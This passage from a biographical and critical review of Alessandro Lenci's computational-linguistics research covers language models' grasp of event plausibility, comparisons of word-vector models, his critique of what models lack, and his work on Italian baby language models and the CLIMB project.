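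- In 128 pairs, swapping the nouns makes the event impossible, or nearly so: "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher".
- In 129 pairs, the swap only makes it unlikely: "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

A model's score for a sentence is the sum of the logarithms of its word probabilities (slightly adapted for BERT and RoBERTa). The model is right if the plausible sentence gets the higher score, so guessing gives 50 per cent. For the human baseline, the team asked people to rate each sentence from 1 to 7 and averaged at least 18 ratings. The results, in per cent correct, were:

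| | Possible or impossible | Likely or unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 95 |
| MPT (2023) | 97 | 84 |
| RoBERTa | 98 | 78 |
| BERT | 95 | 77 |
| GPT-J | 93 | 75 |
| GPT-2 | 95 | 74 |
| Structured distributional model | 90 | 49 |

All five language models did well on impossible events and much less well on unlikely ones. The structured model, despite its slots and prototypes, could not tell likely events from unlikely ones, as in the sentences about the nanny and the boy. The human scores are slightly inflated because the team excluded participants whose ratings for possible and impossible sentences differed by less than a point, which helps to explain the perfect 100, and because an average of many people's ratings is steadier than one person's. Neither point explains why the language models' scores fell by 13 to 22 percentage points between impossible and unlikely events, while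 people's fell by 5.

The models also had some trouble with unusual events that didn't involve two people. In 395 pairs from DTFit, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", the object is always a thing and the worse sentence is merely unusual. The language models averaged 89 per cent on these pairs, compared with 96 for impossible events and 78 for unlikely ones, while people scored 99.

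Kauf and colleagues suggest two causes. Verbs broadly restrict their nouns, for instance only living things buy, and text gives a model few exceptions to learn from. Likelihood is harder to learn because people write about what is surprising and leave out what everyone knows. Baroni and Lenci had met the same problem with the colour of bananas, which people seldom mention.

The first explanation also limits what the high scores show. Almost all the impossible sentences put an inanimate thing in a role that needs a living one, so a model could score well by learning which nouns go with which verbs, without any wider grasp of what can happen. As a better test for later work, the team proposed impossible sentences such as "The man was killed twice", in which every noun is of the right type for its verb.

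The study also tested whether a model's scores stay consistent when sentences are reworded. The language models' scores for active and passive versions of the same sentences correlated at 0.79 or more, compared with 0.96 for people's ratings. For synonymous sentences, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer", the correlation was at most 0.56, compared with 0.90 for people. This supports part of what Pedinotti and colleagues had said about synonyms, but again the scores mix plausibility with word frequency. Kauf and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence's raw probability does not directly measure its plausibility.

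The models behind these results are now old. BERT dates from 2018, and even MPT, with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), is far behind the models of 2026. The study gave a reason to expect improvement, since accuracy on unlikely events rose steadily with size across seven models that predict the next word, though the gap did not close.

Lenci and his collaborators later extended these tests. In 2023 Maria Cassese, Alessandro Bondielli and Lenci tested event plausibility in models that learn from images as well as text, since images might supply some of the information that writers leave out. Davide Testa, Chersoni and Lenci built a dataset that combines typicality with ellipsis, where a sentence omits words that the reader must fill in. In 2024 Kauf, Chersoni, Lenci, Fedorenko and Ivanova reported that log probabilities reliably estimate plausibility,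 both in base models and in models further trained to follow instructions. This supports using the 2022 method on a newer type of model.

### Three generations of word vectors

Lenci's other main collaborator in these years was Magnus Sahlgren, a computational linguist who had worked on Random Indexing. This method gives every context word a random vector and represents a word by adding up the vectors of its neighbours. In 2022 the two published a large comparison of distributional models with Patrick Jeuniaux, Amaru Cuba Gyllensten and Martina Miliani. They distinguished three generations:

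- **Count models**, such as Distributional Memory, record how often words occur with their contexts.
- **Predict models**, which spread in the 2010s, are small neural networks that learn a vector for each word by predicting its neighbours, or the word from them. Skip-gram and CBOW are examples.
- **Contextual models**, such as BERT, produce a new vector each time a word occurs, so that "bank" gets different vectors beside "river" and beside "loan".

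The team built 44 models of the first two generations from the same text and tested each on 33 datasets, for a total of 1,452 experiments. Twenty-five datasets tested word meaning directly, through synonyms, similarity ratings, categories and analogies. The other eight used the vectors in practical tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable.

No model was best on every task. The method of building vectors affected the results most, the type of context less, and the number of dimensions hardly at all. Predict models had the best average ranks, but except on the practical tasks, they often did not differ significantly from well-tuned count models. Random Indexing, Sahlgren's own method, ranked near the bottom, so he is unlikely to have biased the comparison in its favour.

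To get one vector per word from BERT, the team averaged the vectors it produced for the word in up to ten sentences. They tested three versions on the 25 direct tests, and the older models did better on most of them, sometimes by as much as 20 points. Earlier studies had found the reverse, which Lenci and his co-authors attributed to poor tuning of the older models. This is plausible, because their BERT scores were about as good as the earlier ones, while their older models did much better than in those studies. But they compared BERT with the best of 44 models on each dataset, which gave the older models more chances to do well than BERT had with three versions. They also tested only one contextual model and acknowledged that more sentences per word might help it.

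The result therefore concerns words out of context, and is little evidence of how well BERT handles sentences. *Where's the Learning in Representation Learning for Compositional Semantics* (2022), by other researchers, cites it to justify using the older kind of vector for judging verb–noun pairs, since people had rated those pairs without seeing a full sentence.

The team also tested whether the models agree with each other. For a sample of 1,000 words, they computed the similarity of every pair in each model, then correlated these similarities between models. The average correlation was 0.44 for the most frequent words but only 0.17 for words that occurred 100 to 500 times, although all but the BERT models were trained on the same text. So for rarer words, similarity depends heavily on how a model turns contexts into numbers.

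### The book

In 2023, Lenci and Sahlgren published *Distributional Semantics*, a general account of the field, with Cambridge University Press. They treat the subject as a theory of meaning, a method for building representations, a computational framework for acquiring meaning from language data, and a hypothesis about the mind. This hypothesis, that language use helps to shape meaning, is close to the strong version of the distributional hypothesis that Lenci set out in 2008.

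Kauf and colleagues cite the book for the view that language models are the latest generation of distributional semantic models, a line that began with tables of counts. They also cite it, along with an article by Lenci from the same year, for a doubt about that whole line. Learning to predict words organises them mainly by similarity and association, which does not always produce robust concepts and relations. Lenci had met this difficulty in 2008 with "car" and "vehicle", and it remained in models that could write fluent text.

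## His account of what language models lack, and his present work (2023–2026)

In *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis*, Lenci (2023) turned this doubt into a general account of what language models lack. He first questioned ChatGPT on 15 January 2023, about six weeks after its release, and it did well. It worked out from two comparisons that John was richer than Mark. When Mary answered John's invitation to the cinema with "Tomorrow, you have an exam", ChatGPT interpreted this as a hint that he should study instead. It also calculated that someone with 10,300 euros and a debt of 4,725 couldn't afford a 7,300-euro car.

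If a person gave these answers, we would credit them with knowledge of English, money and other people. Lenci asks whether we should credit a machine with the same knowledge. He points out that hardly anyone thinks Google Translate understands what it translates, although it uses the same technology.

Lenci limits his question to the "core knowledge" that a model gains from learning to predict the next word. ChatGPT grew out of GPT-3, which learned to do this from about 499 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). ChatGPT's developers then trained it further using people's judgements of its answers, but Lenci leaves this further training aside.

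### Grounding and rules

One well-known argument that language models lack understanding concerns grounding. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very intelligent octopus that listens in on two people's messages and learns which signals tend to go together. Eventually it can join the conversation, but it doesn't know what the words refer to. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker wants to communicate about something outside language. On that definition, a model trained only on text can't learn meaning, however much it processes. Bender and other colleagues later called such a model a "stochastic parrot".

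Lenci replies that vectors without grounding can still acquire it. Older symbolic AI had difficulty with grounding because it stored the concept of a dog as a discrete symbol and had to connect it to images, which are continuous data. Neural networks turn text, images and video into lists of numbers, so a single network can combine them. DALL·E 2, a 2022 program that makes pictures from descriptions, already did this.

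He also denies that meaning is only reference. He returns to the aardvark example from his 2008 article and adds Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill's example of "entanglement", a physics term that gets its meaning from its place among the other concepts of quantum theory.

The point about images is a good answer to the claim that networks can't connect words with things. But it leaves out the speaker's intention, the other half of Bender and Koller's definition, because a photograph of a dog doesn't show what someone wants to say about the dog.

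An older objection, which Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised against the networks of the 1980s, is that neural networks don't generalise by rule. Anyone who understands "The black cat chases the brown dog" also understands "The black dog chases the brown cat", because the two sentences use the same words in the same structure. Iris Berent and Gary Marcus renewed the objection in 2019. A rule has variables, so it applies to every member of a category, even one unlike anything the learner has met. For example, if "vlim" is a verb, its past tense is "vlimmed". Berent and Marcus hold that a network extends what it has learned only to cases that resemble its training examples.

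Lenci answers that natural language is only partly rule-governed. The meaning of a word shifts with the words around it ("red" is a different colour in "red hair" than in "red wine"), and many patterns have gaps. English speakers say "tell me this" but not "explain me this", though the two verbs have similar meanings. People seem to extend such patterns by similarity to what they have heard, which neural networks are good at and symbolic models have more trouble with.

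Lenci does, however, accept the results of experiments in which networks failed to apply a pattern consistently, including the event-knowledge studies he co-wrote, and he agrees that some human reasoning depends on fully abstract rules. He disagrees with Berent and Marcus mainly about how much of language depends on such rules.

### Associations without structured knowledge

Lenci credits language models with recovering far more meaning from text, through prediction, than anyone had imagined. He writes that people also behave like stochastic parrots at times, because they often settle for a rough interpretation that is good enough for the purpose. But people can reason more deeply when they need to.

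Lenci thinks the main problem with language models is that they lack structured knowledge, which is knowledge organised to support inference. He also describes what they lack as "theories" of the world and of other minds. He considers this a bigger problem than the facts that writers leave out, which pictures might supply. He blames the arrangement of word vectors by similarity and association, and thinks it explains why models did much worse than people in four areas reviewed by Kyle Mahowald and colleagues: formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation, and reasoning about what others think.

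In his first example, Lenci asked GPT-3 for the height of a 60-year-old tree that was 180 cm tall last year and has since grown 20 cm. GPT-3 answered 200 cm. He then replaced the tree with his friend John, also 60, and got the same answer. The arithmetic is correct, but 60-year-old men don't grow taller, and an intelligent respondent would have pointed this out.

This example is weaker than it looks. A person who took the question for a school exercise might also answer 200. Lenci also acknowledges that GPT-3's vectors might contain the relevant "theory" and that the model might not use it. That would be a different fault, which adding knowledge wouldn't fix.

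The Cicero example is harder to dismiss. GPT-3 correctly gave his dates as 106–43 BC, then stated that Columbus had introduced tobacco to Europe in 1492. When Lenci asked what Cicero smoked, it replied that he didn't smoke, because smoking was uncommon in his lifetime, but that he had written extensively about tobacco and warned people against it. GPT-3 had just produced both dates, but failed to infer from them that Cicero couldn't have written about tobacco. Pictures of Cicero or of tobacco would not have helped.

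As a remedy, Lenci proposes combining neural language models with structured knowledge, which would join the flexibility of vectors to the inferential power of symbols. SIMPLE's entry for "violin" is a small example of what the symbolic part might contain. He doesn't explain how to build the rest without as much labour as SIMPLE required.

### Testing the diagnosis

Lenci's examples of success in the article come from ChatGPT, and his examples of failure come from GPT-3. He doesn't report how ChatGPT answered the questions about John and Cicero. This fits his decision not to consider further training, but his examples therefore don't show a failure in the best system of the day.

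His group later tested newer models and still found weaknesses. *ExpliCa* (Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on sentences that link two events by cause or only by time, with connectives such as "so" and "then". Even the top models struggled to reach 80 per cent accuracy. The models tended to confuse temporal relations with causal ones, and the order in which a sentence presented the events strongly affected their performance. Lenci's diagnosis predicts this kind of mistake, because causes and effects occur together in text, but so do events that merely follow each other.

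Matteo Radaelli, Chersoni, Lenci and Giosuè Baggio returned to sentences like "John began the book", this time in Norwegian. The models had difficulty inferring the unstated activity. In a second study, 17 models generally did better when the sentence's grammatical subject suggested the activity. Some of the difficulty may come from a lack of data, since there is far less Norwegian than English text to learn from.

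These results are poor evidence about the models of late 2026, which have solved mathematical problems open for decades. Each step of a long proof must follow from earlier ones, which associations between words don't guarantee. In 2023 Lenci thought it unlikely that models would gain key inferential skills without structured knowledge. For formal reasoning, this now looks wrong as a claim about whole systems. He could reply that much of the new ability comes from the further training he had set aside, and that some systems check their proofs with symbolic programs, which is close to what he proposed. Both replies would make his diagnosis narrower than it sounded in 2023.

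Success in mathematics is weaker evidence about everyday knowledge and other minds. Current models would very probably answer the questions about John and Cicero correctly, but that would also be weak evidence, because the article has been public since 2023 and may be in their training text.

GPT-3 can answer the same question differently each time, and Lenci reports in a footnote that it sometimes correctly replied that the Romans did not know tobacco. Since most of its replies were wrong, he called the right one "a mere accident" and took it as further confirmation that the model lacked structured knowledge. This was reasonable for GPT-3, but as a general policy it would make the diagnosis impossible to refute, because any right answer could be dismissed as luck.

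Repeated tests can rule out luck. Suppose a model relying on shallow association answers questions like the one about Cicero correctly one time in five. Its chance of answering ten independent questions about different people and things correctly is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The questions would have to be new, and some would have to describe possible events, so that a model couldn't pass by always objecting.

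If a model passed, Lenci could still say that it had learned subtler associations. He wrote in 2023 that bigger models would make the "illusion" of understanding more perfect without changing what they are, a claim that no number of correct answers can refute.

But his diagnosis is a claim about how models organise what they learn, which researchers can investigate directly. Suppose they found where a network represents the period in which Cicero lived, and changed it to the seventeenth century. If the model then answered that Cicero might have smoked, drunk coffee and owned printed books, that would be strong evidence against Lenci, because one piece of stored information would be supporting many inferences. If each answer depended on a separate pattern, and changing one left the others unchanged, that would support him.

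Lenci has moved towards this kind of research. In *Perché l'Intelligenza Artificiale crede di fare a meno della teoria linguistica*, a talk he gave in Naples in November 2024, he said that we don't know what information language models' internal representations encode, or how their internal states cause their behaviour. This is more cautious than his 2023 statement that the models' vectors are arranged mainly by association and similarity.

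In Naples he recommended mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find causal links between parts of a network, the information they carry and what the model does. This is difficult partly because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first one's internal vectors, is meant to separate these by expressing each vector as a combination of a few features that people can interpret. Bondielli, Passaro and Lenci applied this method to small Italian language models in 2025 and, according to the title of their paper, found "partially interpretable" features.

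### What is left for linguists

The full title of the Naples talk means "Why artificial intelligence thinks it can do without linguistic theory, but in reality won't be able to". Until recently, Lenci said, engineers took their categories from linguistics. They either wrote rules or trained programs on sentences that people had labelled with grammatical structures. Large language models are the first talking machines that people have built without a direct contribution from linguistic theory. He gave linguistics three tasks in this new situation:

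- to find out how far these machines really use language as people do;
- to explain what the models know and why they succeed or fail;
- to identify the biases that allow people to learn a language from limited data and with limited mental resources.

To show the scale of the third problem, he cited an estimate that ChatGPT's training data correspond to 36,540 person-years of language. He also thinks linguists will have to give up some of their assumptions and develop a theory of language in terms of vectors, matrices and probabilities.

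One of Lenci's proposals is "linguistic alignment", by which he means matching a model's internal features, and the causal relations among them, to the structures of human language, guided by linguistic theory and experiments. In AI research, "alignment" usually means making a system act as people intend. His 2023 article has little more than a footnote on the risks of AI, which mentions education, misinformation and forged documents, and the slides of the Naples talk don't cover risk or regulation.

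### Baby language models for Italian

The third task requires models that learn from a realistic amount of language. A baby language model is a small model trained on roughly as much language as a child encounters. In Naples, Lenci described CLEVER, a nationally funded project that planned two stages for Italian. The preschool stage would use about 60 million tokens from children's books, films and transcribed speech. The stage for age ten would use about 100 million, including schoolbooks and television.

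The work began in 2024 with a way to measure progress. Lenci, Luca Capone of the CoLing Lab, Alice Suozzi of Ca' Foscari University in Venice and Lebani (by then also at Ca' Foscari) adapted four standard language tests for Italian children and gave them to Minerva, a large model trained from scratch on Italian, which scored like a four-year-old.

Suozzi, Capone and colleagues then trained four baby models on 25 million words (*BAMBI*, 2025). The models learned grammar fairly well and meaning less well, and the large models used for comparison did not do much better. *BabyBabelLM* (2025), a multilingual collection of training text for such models, reuses some of the team's data, including children's songs.

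A second study that year, *BAMBI Goes to School* (Capone, Suozzi et al., 2025), evaluated language models on the tests Italian schools give from the second year to the thirteenth. The team trained models with about 136 million parameters on 86 million words of speech to children and media for children and teenagers. Some models were trained on the material in order of difficulty, others in random order. For comparison, the team trained the same kind of network on an equal amount of ordinary web text. They also tested five larger models, including a version of Minerva trained on 2.48 trillion tokens.

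No model got more than 60 per cent of the 1,117 questions right. The larger models did better overall, and the baby models had the lowest scores up to the tenth year. Capone and colleagues still suggest that small models can develop robust grammatical knowledge, because some of theirs matched larger ones on language questions in the second and sixth years. But the test has only two such questions for the second year and nine for the sixth.

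The results for the thirteenth year are no more reliable. Some baby models were among the best there, but on only 33 questions. No model correctly answered any of the 20 language questions for that year. Random guessing among four options would get about five right, so the questions or the scoring may be faulty.

The study doesn't show a clear advantage for child-friendly material either. After further training to follow instructions, the model trained on web text was among the strongest of the small ones. This matters less for studying how children learn than for building better software, but it suggests that more childlike data won't necessarily produce more human-like abilities.

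The work continued in April 2026, when the University of Pisa advertised a 12-month research grant of €25,000 for training and analysing a baby language model for Italian (University of Pisa, 2026).

### CLIMB and present posts

On 23 June 2026 the European Research Council's *ERC Advanced Grants 2025 List of Principal Investigators* (2026) included Lenci's project CLIMB ("Cognitively-Inspired Language Models for Investigating Human Language Acquisition and Processing"). The Advanced Grant, for established researchers, is worth about €2.5 million over five years, according to the CoLing Lab. intoscana's *Università di Pisa* (2026) lists the project's six languages as Italian, English, French, German, Norwegian and Chinese.

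The team will train models on text, speech and images, ordered by stage of child development. They will also build in biases that linguistics and psychology suggest, test the models against data on human behaviour and bodily responses, and track how internal representations emerge during training, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. According to the project description, large language models achieve near "superhuman" performance but also need superhuman amounts of data, which makes them poor models of how people learn.

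In 2023 Lenci wanted to join structured knowledge to a neural model, whereas CLIMB will try to find out which data and biases make a model learn more as people do. It could also help test the strong distributional hypothesis, because researchers can change a model's input and keep everything else the same, which they can't do throughout a child's upbringing. They would still need to confirm a model's results in people.

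The social part of the plan looks difficult. The project description lists social interaction among the things that large models leave out, but a model that learns only from recorded speech and images doesn't interact with anyone the way children do when they ask questions and get answers.

Lenci became director of Pisa's Department of Philology, Literature and Linguistics by a decree of 27 June 2024, according to the University of Pisa. In August 2026 he still held that post and also directed the CoLing Lab, according to Academia Europaea's *Alessandro Lenci awarded an ERC 2025 Advanced Grant for the project CLIMB*. Academia Europaea, a European academy of scholars and scientists, had elected him to its linguistics section in 2025. In July of that year, the members of SIGLEX, the ACL's special interest group on the lexicon, elected him vice-president, according to Apidianaki (2025), *SIGLEX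 election results*.
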